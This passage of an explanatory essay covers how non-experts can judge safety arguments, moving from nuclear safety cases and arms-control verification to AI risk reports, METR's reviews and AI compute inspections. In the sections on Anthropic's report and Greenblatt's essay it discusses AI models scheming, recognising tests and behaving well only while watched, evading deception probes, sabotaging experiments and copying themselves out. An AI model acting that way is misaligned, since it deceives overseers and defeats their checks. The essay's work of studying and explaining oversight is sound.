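But the reset is limited evidence that simpler safety cases improve safety. The main motives were cost and delay. Fingleton called Britain the most expensive place in the world to build nuclear projects, and the government had asked for faster delivery and better value without compromising safety. The review only predicted that simpler processes would improve safety, and it acknowledged that the sector already had an excellent safety record under the old system. Accidents are so rare that it could take decades to tell from the accident record whether the change has helped or harmed safety.

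A better early test would be to ask managers and inspectors to find planted errors in old and new safety cases for the same plant. They might find more errors in a shorter document, or they might miss some because it leaves out the detail that would have revealed them.

### Testing the person who decides

Shortening a safety case doesn't guarantee that the person who signs it understands it. AI makes this problem worse because it can produce a fluent, well-organised safety argument that nobody has thought through. Barrett and colleagues propose that decision-makers also write a "personal understanding statement", in which they claim to understand enough to make this particular decision and give evidence for that claim.

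The statement covers the argument for safety, the system and its surroundings, the decision itself, and why this is the right decision to consider. Understanding the first three may not help if the decision-maker is considering the wrong decision. For example, a minister might understand perfectly why a train is safe on one route when the real question is whether to run it on another.

For each part, decision-makers say whether they have "direct grasp" or are relying on warranted deference. Direct grasp means they can reconstruct the reasoning and defend it themselves. Those who defer can't do that, but they must know what role the part plays in the argument and give good reasons to trust the people who produced it. For example, an official might work through the train's braking formula herself but defer to a laboratory on the speed sensor. She would then need to explain why the laboratory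 deserves her trust, which raises the difficulties about choosing experts that Goldman described.

Decision-makers also keep a register of what they don't understand. Each entry records how well they understand the item and whether the decision depends on understanding it. The official may not know how the laboratory tested the sensor, but she might judge that she needs only the result. If the train will run in winter and she doesn't understand why the engineers assumed a dry track, that gap matters. She then has to learn more, find good reasons to defer, or refuse to decide.

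The register shows what decision-makers don't know, and an auditor can read it later. But people can easily misuse the distinction between needing a result and needing to know how someone got it. For example, the Nimrod project team could have written that it needed BAE's findings but not its methods. If a decision depends on a result, someone has to confirm that the result is right, and the register is safe only if each entry that relies on a result names that person.

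To test understanding, Barrett and colleagues suggest checking whether decision-makers can do five things:

- trace how the main claims follow from the evidence
- explain the argument in their own words
- predict what would happen to it if something changed
- raise plausible objections
- say how the argument would have to be revised to support the decision

Some of the exercises are deliberately awkward, and a decision-maker might have to defend the safety case without help from software or find the flaw in a convincing answer written by an AI. For the train, a prediction test could involve working out what happens if the brakes work only half as well. Someone who understands the formula will say that the stopping distance doubles, which someone who has memorised the summary may miss.

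### What the trial left untested

Four people with backgrounds in safety engineering, strategy, autonomous vehicles and philosophy tried the method over 12 weeks, with support from a team leader and the method's developer. They played the staff of RobotCorp, an imaginary company whose robots work alongside people. Its chief executive wanted to use a coding agent based on Google's Gemini 2.5 to write the robots' software.

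The team first considered borrowing a safety case that Google DeepMind had published for Gemini. In it, DeepMind argued that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly working against the people it serves. But DeepMind made that claim only for use inside Google, where it could assume its own oversight was in place. Barrett and colleagues also took "severe" to mean more than $1 billion in harm, while RobotCorp wanted losses below $10 million. A non-specialist could have noticed both problems by reading the top claim carefully.

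While working through the remaining doubts, the team narrowed the plan from general use across the company to writing product code. It added controls, and eventually changed the decision from whether to deploy the agent to whether to pay for more controls and evidence. Comparing the argument with British guidance on insider threats also revealed dangers the argument had left out, such as an AI helping a malicious employee.

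Writing the personal statements made the participants admit gaps in their understanding, even though they had built the safety case themselves. This is encouraging, because a busy executive who has only read the finished document will probably have more gaps.

However, the team did not give its tests of understanding to anyone. It also lacked real evidence about the new controls and did not analyse how much risk and doubt would remain. The trial therefore shows that people can write such tests, but not that executives who pass them make better decisions. Nor does it rule out that an executive could pass by rehearsing with an assistant beforehand. Bloomfield also helped to invent the method, so an independent trial would be more convincing.

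Barrett and colleagues leave open how to justify a chain of deference. A chief executive may rely on a technology chief, who relies on a head of research, who relies on the safety engineers. If each of the three handoffs conveys an accurate picture 90% of the time (an invented figure) and errors are independent, the chief executive gets an accurate picture only 73% of the time. The chief executive could shorten the chain by spending an afternoon with the safety engineers.

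### A risk report from an AI developer

AI companies have begun to publish arguments that resemble safety cases. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes a long argument about misalignment, meaning an AI pursuing aims its developers didn't intend. Two of the argument's eight main claims are that the models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities and that Anthropic's safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from the misalignment the company knows about.

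The third claim is that severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour in general is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Anthropic supports it with four weaker sub-claims, based respectively on experience with earlier models, deliberate attempts to train models badly, how the company trained the current models, and tests of those models. Two of the sub-claims are that hidden misalignment is "unlikely", and the other two are that it is only "somewhat unlikely".

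The four sub-claims, like approvals from several reviewers, together support a much stronger conclusion only if their evidence wouldn't all be misleading for the same reason. A non-specialist can see this and ask Anthropic what might make several kinds of evidence misleading at once. One possible cause, which Anthropic lists among the report's limitations, is that models may recognise tests more often than the company thinks. That could distort both the tests of current models and the experience with earlier ones. Specialists would have to judge how large the effect is.

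### What METR saw

In October, three researchers at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the argument about misalignment. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. That reason will weaken as models improve, and they gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training.

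They also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. The second criticism is more damaging, because if the company would have reached much the same conclusion about a more dangerous model, its reassurance is weak evidence of safety. Approval from the lenient reviewer who passed 90% of shams is weak evidence for the same reason.

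They based part of their judgement on Anthropic's internal version of the report, which contained examples missing from the published one. Those examples made them think that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An outsider who carefully checked every step of the published argument would therefore have been too confident in the monitoring. Technical training would not have corrected this, because the outsider had no access to the missing examples.

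The public has to decide whether to trust METR, and some of the relevant facts are easy to understand. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the October review. Jurkovic and colleagues report that Anthropic made no redactions and that they changed none of their conclusions during the company's review before publication. They describe their own review as fairly light because they had only the internal report to work from.

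METR had more access for two reviews it published in November, about whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to say whether its findings depended on redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. The table is similar to the register of what a decision-maker doesn't understand, except that it lists what readers aren't allowed to see.

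In the companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. A minister can't settle this disagreement without the evidence, but can ask Anthropic what it would do differently if METR were right.

Outside reviewers also catch simple mistakes. In an earlier review, in May, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's February report, which relied partly on a survey about how people inside the company used the model. METR found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no", and that the sample was too small and the questions too coarse to reveal much about the overall risk. METR still agreed with Anthropic's conclusion because of other evidence that had appeared since the model's release. An official who looked only at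 whether METR agreed would have missed its finding that the report itself did not justify that conclusion.

Critics doubt that METR is independent enough for this role. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators such as METR continuing access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the supervisors who work inside some banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, replied that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can take away any authority it has. Gyges also quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and argues that an accountant with ties that close might have to withdraw from an audit.

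METR has published unflattering findings about Anthropic, which is some evidence that these ties haven't silenced it. But a company with a veto can block a damaging review, and the public would then have no finding to judge METR by. Gyges's point about authority is harder to answer, because a bank supervisor has legal powers and doesn't need the bank's consent to stay, whereas METR can only inform people who might act. Governments could supply that authority by requiring companies to admit evaluators and forbidding them to veto what the evaluators publish.

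### Evidence from behaviour

Even an evaluator with full access may find evidence it can't explain to anyone else. Researchers can look for signs of deception in an AI model's internal calculations, for example by training a detector, called a probe, to recognise patterns linked to lying. Ryan Greenblatt argues in Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* that this kind of evidence is unlikely to persuade company leaders or officials to do anything costly.

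Suppose a probe signals that an AI's plan for a new computer system is a deliberate trap, but no human can see the flaw, even after an explanation. Greenblatt expects leaders would carry on, even if strong theory and experiments supported the probe. He thinks they would need to see the AI do something that many people could recognise as bad, such as trying to copy itself out of the company, and he warns that even this might not be enough.

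He still sees uses for looking inside models. A probe could help researchers find an input that makes the AI misbehave openly, and they could then show people the behaviour. It could also help people interpret an incident, for instance by providing evidence of whether an AI sabotaged an experiment on purpose. Engineers who trust the probe could quietly take more precautions.

A model's behaviour can also mislead people. Greenblatt notes that researchers who search hard enough may be able to make any model look misaligned. If a harmless quirk makes a model write something sinister in response to one prompt in a million, a search through ten million prompts will find about ten examples. Anyone shown a shocking transcript should therefore ask how many prompts the researchers tried, a question that takes no expertise to ask.

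A more serious problem is that an AI that recognises a test may behave well until the test is over. If leaders act only on bad behaviour, they may have no grounds to act until the AI does real damage. Greenblatt acknowledges that once an AI's harmful actions become too subtle for people to understand even with help, it could get away with them without leaving convincing evidence. Internal evidence is therefore most valuable in the cases where he thinks people will ignore it.

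One reader of the essay thought it challenged interpretability researchers to explain their findings better. Another worried about the essayist's hope that developers could use detectors to improve their training methods, because a model trained against a detector may learn to evade it. Greenblatt's case for such training depends on the detector being robust, and an overseer would need specialists to judge whether it was.

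People also accept evidence from instruments they don't understand. Most people don't know how a smoke alarm works, but they leave the building when it sounds because they have seen alarms respond to smoke. Officials could come to trust a probe in a similar way. Suppose they give researchers 20 models, ten of which another team has secretly trained to deceive, and the probe identifies exactly those ten. Someone choosing ten at random would succeed about once in 185,000 attempts. This test is like the one that would have exposed the fake bomb detectors, and an official can run it without understanding the probe.

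Models that a team has trained to deceive may differ internally from a model that became deceptive on its own, and the probe might detect only the first kind. Specialists would have to assess this gap in the test. Greenblatt offers no experiment to support his prediction about what leaders will believe. Successful blind tests might persuade more leaders than he expects, though probably fewer when a product worth billions is at stake.

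For that situation, Greenblatt suggests settling the consequences in advance. A company could commit, perhaps in a binding contract, to suspend a model if an agreed detector gives a certain reading. Specialists would still have to choose the detector and the reading, but before anyone knew which model would be flagged. An official would then only have to find out what the detector had shown and whether the company had kept its promise.

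## How nuclear rivals chose limits and instruments both could check

A company that agrees in advance to obey a detector still has to trust whoever built it. The United States and the Soviet Union did not trust each other when they began to limit their nuclear weapons in the 1970s, so they chose limits that each could check from a distance. They counted launchers, the silos and submarine tubes that hold long-range missiles, although the danger came from the missiles' warheads.

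### Counting silos

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks produced their first agreement, SALT I, in 1972. According to the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*, the agreement held the United States to its existing 1,054 silos and the Soviet Union to its existing 1,618, and did not address warhead numbers. The U.S. Department of Defense's official history gives the ceilings for submarine missiles as 744 for the United States and 950 for the Soviet Union.

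Missile silos are large and fixed, so analysts can count them in satellite photographs, but the photographs can't show how many warheads are under a missile's nose cone. Dewey (1987) explained in *The Verification Issue* that counting warheads would have required inspectors on the ground, whom Moscow refused to admit. Lowenthal (1982) wrote in *The START Proposal* that the choice to limit launchers partly reflected what the two sides could monitor.

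The Soviet Union at first treated photography from space as a violation of its airspace, then dropped the objection in 1963 without explaining why. SIPRI's *Technology and politics* suggests that Soviet leaders had realised satellites were as useful to them as to the Americans. Satellite photography is hard to block, because a country has to attack the satellite or hide its missile silos. Radio signals from missile tests are much easier to protect, and the Soviet Union began encrypting its own in the mid-1970s.

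The two governments could therefore use satellites to check the limit on launchers, but their citizens could not check it themselves. The US government did not admit until 1978 that it photographed Soviet territory from space. Krass (1985) observed in *Verification* that most people will never be able to assess monitoring technology for themselves, even if governments publish everything about it. He still wanted governments to release more photographs. NATO's commander had said that secret pictures of river-crossing equipment showed the Soviet bloc preparing to head west, and Krass questioned how anyone could tell from a picture which way an army meant to cross.

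With one warhead on each missile, the Soviet ceilings would have allowed 1,618 + 950 = 2,568 warheads. But engineers in both countries had learned to put several warheads on one missile and aim each at a different target. SALT I did not restrict these multiple warheads, known as MIRVs, and *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) says the Soviet Union used them to expand its arsenal substantially. Lowenthal's figures show that the launcher count revealed little about the number of warheads. At the end of 1979 the Soviet Union had 2,348 launchers for long-range missiles, fewer than SALT I allowed. By 1982 each side had about 7,500 warheads on its missiles.

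Both countries had kept to the limit while the danger it was meant to contain grew, much as a bank can meet its leverage ratio while making riskier loans. The limit may still have helped, because without it they might have dug more silos and filled those with MIRVs too.

### Counting rules and inspectors

SALT II, which the two sides signed in 1979 but the US Senate never ratified, dealt with warheads through a counting rule. Radar and other sensors could observe a missile releasing its warheads in a test flight. Once a country had tested a type of missile with several warheads, the other side could assume that every missile of that type carried the largest number tested:

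warheads counted = missiles of that type × most warheads tested on that type.

Under a rule negotiators called "once MIRVed, all MIRVed", every missile of a type tested with multiple independently targetable warheads counted as carrying them. The rule relied on nobody being willing to go to war with an untested weapon. Harold Brown, the US defence secretary, told the Senate that a missile needed 20 to 30 test flights before anyone could consider it reliable, and that the United States could monitor enough of those flights.

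The rule let each side estimate how many warheads the other had without opening a missile, but it could badly overstate the total. Lowenthal calculated the effect of a strict version under President Reagan's 1982 proposal to limit each side to 5,000 missile warheads.

| Missile | Number deployed | Warheads reportedly carried | Warheads under a strict counting rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minuteman III (US) | 550 | 1,650 | 3,850 |
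| Poseidon (US) | 320 | 2,880–3,200 | 4,480 |
| SS-18 (Soviet) | 308 | 2,108 | 4,312 |

The two types of American missile alone would have counted as 8,330 warheads, although they carried fewer than 5,000. The United States would have had to scrap many of these missiles and would have had a reason to load the rest fully, since the rule counted empty places as warheads. Lowenthal also feared that having fewer missiles to destroy might make a surprise attack more tempting.

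The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty of 1991, or START, combined counting rules with inspections. *New START Verification* (Thielmann, 2010) reports that the treaty limited each side to 6,000 warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers. Each type of missile had an agreed number of warheads, and inspectors could visit a base and confirm that a missile carried no more than that. They could make 12 kinds of inspection, five of them at short notice. Mobile missiles were harder to count from space, so Americans also watched the gate of the Votkinsk factory that made them.

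Even then, the agreed warhead count was partly a convention. The Soviet Union had tested and deployed the SS-18 missile with ten warheads, and START counted it as carrying ten, although it could lift nearly four times as many.

### "Adequate" or "effective"

No combination of satellites and inspectors can find every violation, so the two governments had to decide how much certainty was enough. American administrations in the 1970s asked for "adequate" verification. As SIPRI's *The politics of verification* explains, this meant US intelligence would detect any cheating that posed a significant military risk early enough for the country to respond.

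Brown defended this standard with what he called a double bind. Cheating on a scale small enough to hide would not be worth the political risk, and cheating on a scale large enough to matter would be visible. His argument works if

smallest violation that intelligence would notice < smallest violation that would matter.

Suppose, with invented figures, that each side has 2,000 launchers, an extra 5% would matter, and satellites would notice any group of 50 new ones. A cheat would need 100 extra launchers to gain anything, and the other side would see them. If a later treaty cuts both sides to 500 launchers, an extra 25 would matter, and the same satellites could miss them. Lowenthal argued that deep cuts in general make a successful secret build-up easier, so verification has to improve as arsenals shrink.

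The Reagan administration replaced the standard of "adequate" verification with the stricter "effective" verification. Eugene Rostow, its first arms control director, wanted negotiators to start with the limits that mattered most and then find ways to verify them, instead of limiting only what satellites could detect. He also wanted agreements that left less room for ambiguous situations. SALT I gave him a strong argument, because a perfect count of silos had done little to limit the number of warheads once each missile could carry several (MIRVs).

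Dewey attacked the older standard's assumption that the risk of detection would deter cheating. In the early 1980s the Soviet Union built a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the 1972 treaty on missile defences prohibited it. By his account, US intelligence didn't notice the radar for about 18 months because it didn't know to look there. Even after they found it, Americans argued about how to respond. Others who favoured strictness thought tolerating small violations would encourage larger ones.

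There is also good historical evidence for insisting on some real verification. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention had no verification provisions, and as Thielmann notes, the Soviet Union was soon violating it on a massive scale.

Defenders of "adequate" verification replied that the stricter standard never specified how much checking would be enough. Some supporters of the stricter standard liked to say that the United States had never found anything the Soviets had successfully hidden. No evidence could count against this claim, because it is true by definition. Inspectors can prove that a country has cheated, but they can't prove that it has hidden nothing. SIPRI adds that searching for every minor violation produces more false alarms, and that accepting only treaties free of ambiguity would have ruled out a ban on chemical weapons.

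More monitoring may not create trust. In a psychological experiment that Krass describes, students supervised two workers but could watch only one closely. Both workers produced the same amount, yet nearly all the supervisors treated the less closely watched worker as more trustworthy. They seem to have suspected that the other had worked only because someone was watching.

The Krasnoyarsk radar gives some support to each side. Satellites missed a huge building for over a year because nobody had pointed them at it, a serious objection to Brown's confidence. But American pressure eventually led the Soviet Union to dismantle it, and the double bind did not depend on instant detection. Brown's standard seems more defensible for large arsenals, provided the limits cover the weapons that matter. With small arsenals, Rostow's demands become much harder to avoid.

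### What a missile can carry or what it does carry

The dispute returned with New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010. The treaty limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. For missiles, it counted the warheads on board instead of an agreed number for each missile type. Each side could make ten inspections a year to check the warhead counts.

Bryan Smith had analysed New START for the Senate intelligence committee, some of whose Republican members opposed the treaty. In *Verification After the New START Treaty* (2020), he argued that START's older counting rule was far better. Under START, the United States could count most Russian missiles by satellite and multiply by the number of warheads attributed to each type. Under New START, ten inspections covered only 2–3% of the force each year, and he thought a sample that small could never show whether the warhead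 total was under 1,550.

Sampling is more useful than he allowed. If one missile in ten secretly carried more warheads than Russia had declared, ten random inspections would have about a 65% chance of finding at least one of them (1 − 0.9¹⁰), and 30 inspections over three years would have about a 96% chance. Finding one overloaded missile would prove a declaration false, though not that the total was too high, and that risk might deter a government that fears exposure from cheating.

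Smith's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that New START let each side keep missiles with empty warhead places and store the spare warheads, then load them in a crisis without having cheated beforehand. He cites an estimate that Russia could have increased its missile warheads by about a third this way, and the United States by more. No inspection could prevent this, because the preparations were legal. START's cruder rule had counted most of those empty places as if they held warheads.

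Thielmann had made the opposite case while negotiators were still finishing New START. He thought that verification should serve only to check a treaty's limits, and that simpler limits needed less of it. Satellites had improved greatly since the 1980s, and 15 years of inspections had taught each side a lot about the other's forces. He also pointed out that START's elaborate provisions had been shaped by fear, including American estimates of Soviet strength that later proved exaggerated.

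The Americans had their own reason to count actual warheads. They apparently planned to put different numbers of warheads on the same type of missile on different submarines, so a single agreed number for each type would have overstated their total. Russia had complained for years that a hard cover on American Trident missiles kept its inspectors from confirming how many warheads were underneath.

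New START's count more accurately reflected the forces on any given day, while START's rule protected better against a sudden build-up and depended less on entering the other side's bases. Even Smith accepted that Russia appeared to have complied with New START, though he added that nobody could really know.

### After New START

New START expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the United States and Russia with no agreed limit on their long-range nuclear forces for the first time in decades (Lewis and Stein, *(Just Like) New START is Over*, 2026). Lewis and Stein mentioned a reported informal understanding that neither side would do anything drastic for six months. After the six months, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that Moscow had offered to keep the main limits for a time, but that Washington wanted a better agreement that included China. A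 source told the newspaper that the two countries were not talking.

On 19 November the presidents of China, Russia and the United States met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) found no steps towards limits in their joint statement, and The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reported that they set no timetable. Xi Jinping did not repeat China's usual demand that the other two make deep cuts before it will negotiate, which is a modest sign of movement.

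Each country can still use satellites to count the other's silos and submarines, but New START no longer obliges them to exchange data, admit inspectors or refrain from interfering with each other's monitoring satellites. Inspections had already stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023. Either side can now legally add warheads to its missiles, and the other has no agreed way to count them.

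### The green light

Negotiators could avoid looking inside warheads as long as they limited only missiles and launchers. A treaty that also covers warheads in storage, or requires countries to dismantle them, would need a way to confirm that an object is a real warhead. Otherwise a country could destroy dummies and keep the weapons.

Warheads give off gamma rays and neutrons in a pattern that a detector can recognise. But the pattern would also help an inspector work out the weapon's design, which every nuclear state keeps secret. Since the early 1990s, engineers have therefore tried to build an information barrier, a device that takes the measurement but shows the inspector only a pass or a fail.

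Both sides have to trust this device, for different reasons. The inspectors must be sure that the result comes from a genuine measurement and that the host hasn't hidden a switch that turns the light green. The host must be sure that the device cannot leak the measurement, even if it breaks down. Specialists call the inspectors' requirement authentication and the host's certification.

Princeton Engineering's *Pac-Man-era microchip could help gobble up nuclear warheads* describes a visit by Russian inspectors to the United States in the early 2000s. The Americans wouldn't let them examine the secret components, and instead showed them a green light on a radiation detector as proof that the components were real. One of the Russians said the test proved only that the Americans had a green LED connected to a battery. The Princeton physicist Alexander Glaser agreed that the device could mean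 nothing to them, because whoever owns the weapon, builds the machine and controls the room can make the light turn green.

Complex electronics make both problems worse, because a modern processor has billions of transistors, enough to hide a switch from the inspectors or a leak from the host. Changing who builds the device only changes which side has to worry. Inspectors would also like to take it apart afterwards, but that is when the host has most reason to refuse, because the device might still contain the secret measurement.

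Engineers knew that simplicity would help but seldom achieved it. *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019) reviews the earlier devices. One American system used five computers, and its successor ran a version of Windows XP. Kütt and Glaser's own first attempt ran Linux on a board with a proprietary processor. In nearly 30 years, nobody had demonstrated an information barrier that satisfied both sides.

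### A computer from the 1980s

Kütt and Glaser then built a barrier based on the 6502, a 1970s processor used in early home computers and arcade machines. It has 4,237 transistors, and hobbyists have photographed the chip, drawn its complete circuit and built a working copy from individual transistors, so it may be the best-understood processor in the world. An engineer in 1975 is also unlikely to have hidden a flaw in the chip to cheat at warhead inspections, because nobody had yet imagined such inspections.

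They used an Apple IIe computer from the early 1980s and added two circuit cards they designed themselves. One card supplies high voltage to a standard radiation detector, in which a crystal flashes when a gamma ray hits it. The other converts each flash into a number from 0 to 255 that depends on the ray's energy. The computer counts how often each number occurs, stops after 262,144 rays and sorts the counts into 12 broad energy bands.

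It then compares the result with a template, which is the same measurement taken from an object that both sides accept as genuine. If Mᵢ is the number of counts in band i and Tᵢ is the number in the template, the computer calculates

χ² = sum over the 12 bands of (Mᵢ − Tᵢ)² ÷ Tᵢ.

This is the chi-squared test, a standard measure of how far counts differ from expected values. If the template has 20,000 counts in one band, a measurement of 20,200 adds only 2 to the score, which chance could easily explain, while 21,500 adds about 112. Kütt and Glaser set the pass mark at 100 for their demonstration. In a real treaty, the two sides would negotiate it, because warheads of the same type differ slightly in age and manufacture.

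The measurement takes a little over two minutes at 2,000 gamma rays a second, a typical rate for an inspection. The researchers had no warhead, so they used a weak cobalt source as the genuine item and the same source with a little caesium nearby as the fake. They measured each 150 times, and the scores clearly separated the two. In 150 measurements of another source, the Apple's results were essentially as good as those of a modern instrument with the same kind of crystal.

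The old hardware performs better than one might expect. It is slow and can't register another gamma ray for about 50 millionths of a second after each one, but at the expected rate this affects fewer than one ray in ten. The low-resolution crystal shows far less detail than the best laboratory detectors, but this is almost an advantage for a template comparison because the device holds less secret information.

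The bigger weaknesses are in parts of the trusted base that the experiment did not examine. Huang's problem of matching a chip to its design remains, because a manufacturer still makes the 6502 and someone could put a new, altered chip in an old case. Kütt and Glaser planned to look for such swaps with high-resolution X-ray microscopes, or to find ways to prove a chip's age. The machine also contains memory chips, a converter and a bought-in high-voltage module, and a cheat needs to alter only one component that affects the result. Kütt and Glaser suggested replacing the module with simple parts that people can inspect, and building a smaller, single-purpose computer.

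A physicist can now check the processor's circuit and the whole program, which is only about 4,000 bytes long. A minister can't do this personally but could hire many people who can.

### Holes in a card

The template creates another problem, because it is as secret as the warhead. If the host stores it electronically, inspectors can't tell whether someone has altered it since the last visit. In *Physical Public Templates for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (2020), Glaser, Barak and colleagues proposed keeping it on a punched card, like those early computers used.

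The host measures a warhead privately and punches the 12 resulting numbers into a card. At the first inspection, the device reads the card and displays its hash, which the inspectors write down. They then choose a reference warhead, perhaps straight from a deployed missile, and the device has to confirm that the warhead matches the card. At every later inspection, they compare the displayed hash with the one they wrote down, so the host can't swap the card unnoticed. The host also punches random holes in the card, because otherwise someone might be able to work out the 12 numbers from the hash by guessing.

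The host can also cover the card with a mask that exposes only some of the holes. Inspectors could then see, for example, that a certain band contained fewer than 8,192 counts, without learning the exact figure. The host reveals a little information, and inspectors can do the check with only eyesight and some arithmetic. If the two countries come to trust each other more, they can cut a larger opening in the mask and keep using the same card.

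Glaser and colleagues had also tried the vintage device on a 4.5-kilogram ball of plutonium, in 2017. All 100 measurements fell well below the pass mark of 30, which a genuine item should exceed only about once in 1,000 measurements. This test was more realistic than the one with cobalt, but it showed only that the device accepts the right object, and a clever fake might still pass. The paper acknowledges that detectors that only measure the radiation an item emits can be defeated, and suggests following them with closer measurements of a few randomly chosen items.

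### Comparing without measuring

An information barrier measures a secret and then hides it. In 2014 Glaser, Boaz Barak and the physicist Robert Goldston proposed a method, adapted from zero-knowledge methods in cryptography, in which nobody measures the secret.

They explained it with an example in which the host has two cups and wants to prove that they contain the same number of beads without revealing that the number is 37. The host secretly prepares two buckets with 63 beads each. The inspector decides at random which cup to empty into which bucket, then counts the beads in both buckets. Each contains 100, so the cups must have matched, but the inspector has not learned how many beads they held.

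A cheating host might have 37 beads in one cup and 30 in the other. The host could put 63 beads in one bucket and 70 in the other, but both totals would reach 100 only if the inspector happened to pair each cup with the matching bucket. The host has a 50% chance of passing once, about a 3% chance of passing five times in a row and less than a 0.1% chance of passing ten times in a row.

In the real version, a beam of neutrons passes through the warhead into rows of small detectors filled with gel. Tiny drops in the gel turn into bubbles when neutrons hit them, so inspectors can count the bubbles without electronics. The host preloads the detectors with the bubbles that a genuine warhead would not produce, just as the buckets held the missing 63 beads. The inspector chooses which set of detectors to use with the reference warhead and which with the one under inspection. If both warheads are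 genuine, every detector ends up with the same total, apart from random variation, and the picture is blank, whereas a fake leaves a visible pattern.

This solves much of the authentication problem, because there is no processor in which to hide a switch. It also gives the host a strong reason to be honest, since a mismatch could reveal part of the design. But a technician who accidentally misaligns a genuine warhead could reveal it too, because the picture will no longer be blank.

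The 2014 paper relied on computer simulations. Two years later, Sébastien Philippe, Goldston, Glaser and Francesco d'Errico tested the idea with real neutrons and arrangements of small steel and aluminium cubes, and could tell whether two arrangements matched. In 2018, Jayson Vavrek, Brian Henderson and Areg Danagoulian at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested a related method. They sent X-rays through stand-in objects and then through a foil containing materials in amounts an inspector would not know, so the measurement combined the effects of the object and the foil. The method distinguished stand-ins for real warheads from stand-ins for fakes, but neither experiment used an actual warhead.

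Almost anyone can follow the argument about the beads, but it takes a physicist to confirm that the bubbles behave like beads. The vintage computer is harder to understand, because its principle involves some statistics, but easier to check, because people can buy the same parts and build their own for about $250, according to Princeton Engineering. It is also easier to take to a weapons store than a neutron source is. Researchers have since proposed similar devices to let rival governments check each other's data centres.

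Both methods only compare one object with another, so they depend on the reference warhead being real. Inspectors can take the reference warhead from a missile chosen at random from those on duty, since a country that filled its deployed missiles with dummies would be disarming itself. Inspectors have no equally simple way to find warheads that the host country never declares.

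## Inspectors, network taps or secure chips: verifying limits on AI computing

Inspectors of an AI treaty would have to worry about undeclared chips, much as nuclear inspectors worry about undeclared warheads. But AI inspectors would have a better place to start counting, because fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced AI chips, according to Scher and Thiergart. They think governments could probably prevent secret production for years by also tracking the specialised machines those factories need.

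Suppose the two governments in the treaty example are the United States and China. They could count chips, place inspectors inside each other's AI companies, record fingerprints of the data that enters and leaves data centres, or build the rules into the chips.

### Counting chips at known sites

In Scher and Thiergart's low-tech method, each country first declares its AI data centres and enters every AI chip in a registry, with its owner and location. Inspectors visit the sites, look for a random sample of the listed chips, and install cameras so that nobody can move chips unnoticed between visits. Owners could also put their chips in a few large facilities, which would leave fewer buildings to watch.

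Inspectors have to recognise each chip when they return. Some chips carry secret digital keys that could identify them, but *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, mentions the much simpler option of sticking glitter to the chip and photographing it. The flakes settle in a random pattern that is very hard to copy, so anyone who can compare two photographs can do the check.

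An inspector who walks through a data centre sees the layout, the equipment and the cables, but Harack and colleagues think it very unlikely that human senses alone would pick up anything highly sensitive. Armed forces are harder to satisfy because they may not want a rival to know where their chips are. Harack and colleagues advise governments to keep AI hardware away from other sensitive equipment, so that inspectors have no reason to go near that equipment.

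Counting the chips in a building doesn't show what they are doing, but it can limit how much computing the owner could hide. Ten thousand chips provide 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, and the training run of 10²⁵ calculations from the earlier example needs about 6.9 million. If the owner proves that permitted work used 7 million chip-hours each month, the 200,000 unexplained hours would take almost three years to add up to such a run. But 35 data centres of this size could finish it in a month by pooling their unexplained hours, so inspectors have to add up those hours across the whole country. Someone also has to confirm, by means other than counting chips, that the permitted work really happened.

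Missing chips cause a similar problem. Suppose factories have made 10 million AI chips and inspectors find 97% of them. The other 300,000 may be broken, lost or in a secret data centre, and 10,000 would be enough to complete the run in a month. As far as Scher and Thiergart know, nobody has centrally tracked the millions of AI chips that already exist.

### Foreign inspectors inside AI companies

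Inspectors would learn far more if they could see the work itself. AI Frontiers' guest commentary *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (August 2026) proposes "whole-lab inspection", in which American inspectors would work inside China's leading AI companies and Chinese inspectors inside America's. They could walk around offices and data centres, question employees, and read (but not change) internal messages, code, work records and logs of what the chips are doing.

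This access would let inspectors check compliance with rules that can't be verified by counting chips. For example, governments might restrict the use of AI systems to design their own successors, or limit post-training, the later stage of training that shapes a model's skills and behaviour. Inspectors could start with the jobs that use the most computing and ask what each one is for.

A commentary in AI Frontiers argues that none of this requires new technology, because AI companies already record most of what inspectors would want to see. They log experiments to track chip use, and most also record employees' screens and keystrokes, according to the commentary. Inspectors would mainly need permission to read these records. This is a good reply to the view that a treaty has to wait for tamper-proof hardware.

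However, the records come from the company under inspection. If that company and its government were cheating together, an inspector who relied only on the logs would be in much the same position as the Russians who saw only a green light. Inspectors in the building can at least compare the logs with the equipment and with what employees tell them. A false story about a large project would have to fit all this evidence, which is hard to arrange when hundreds of people are involved.

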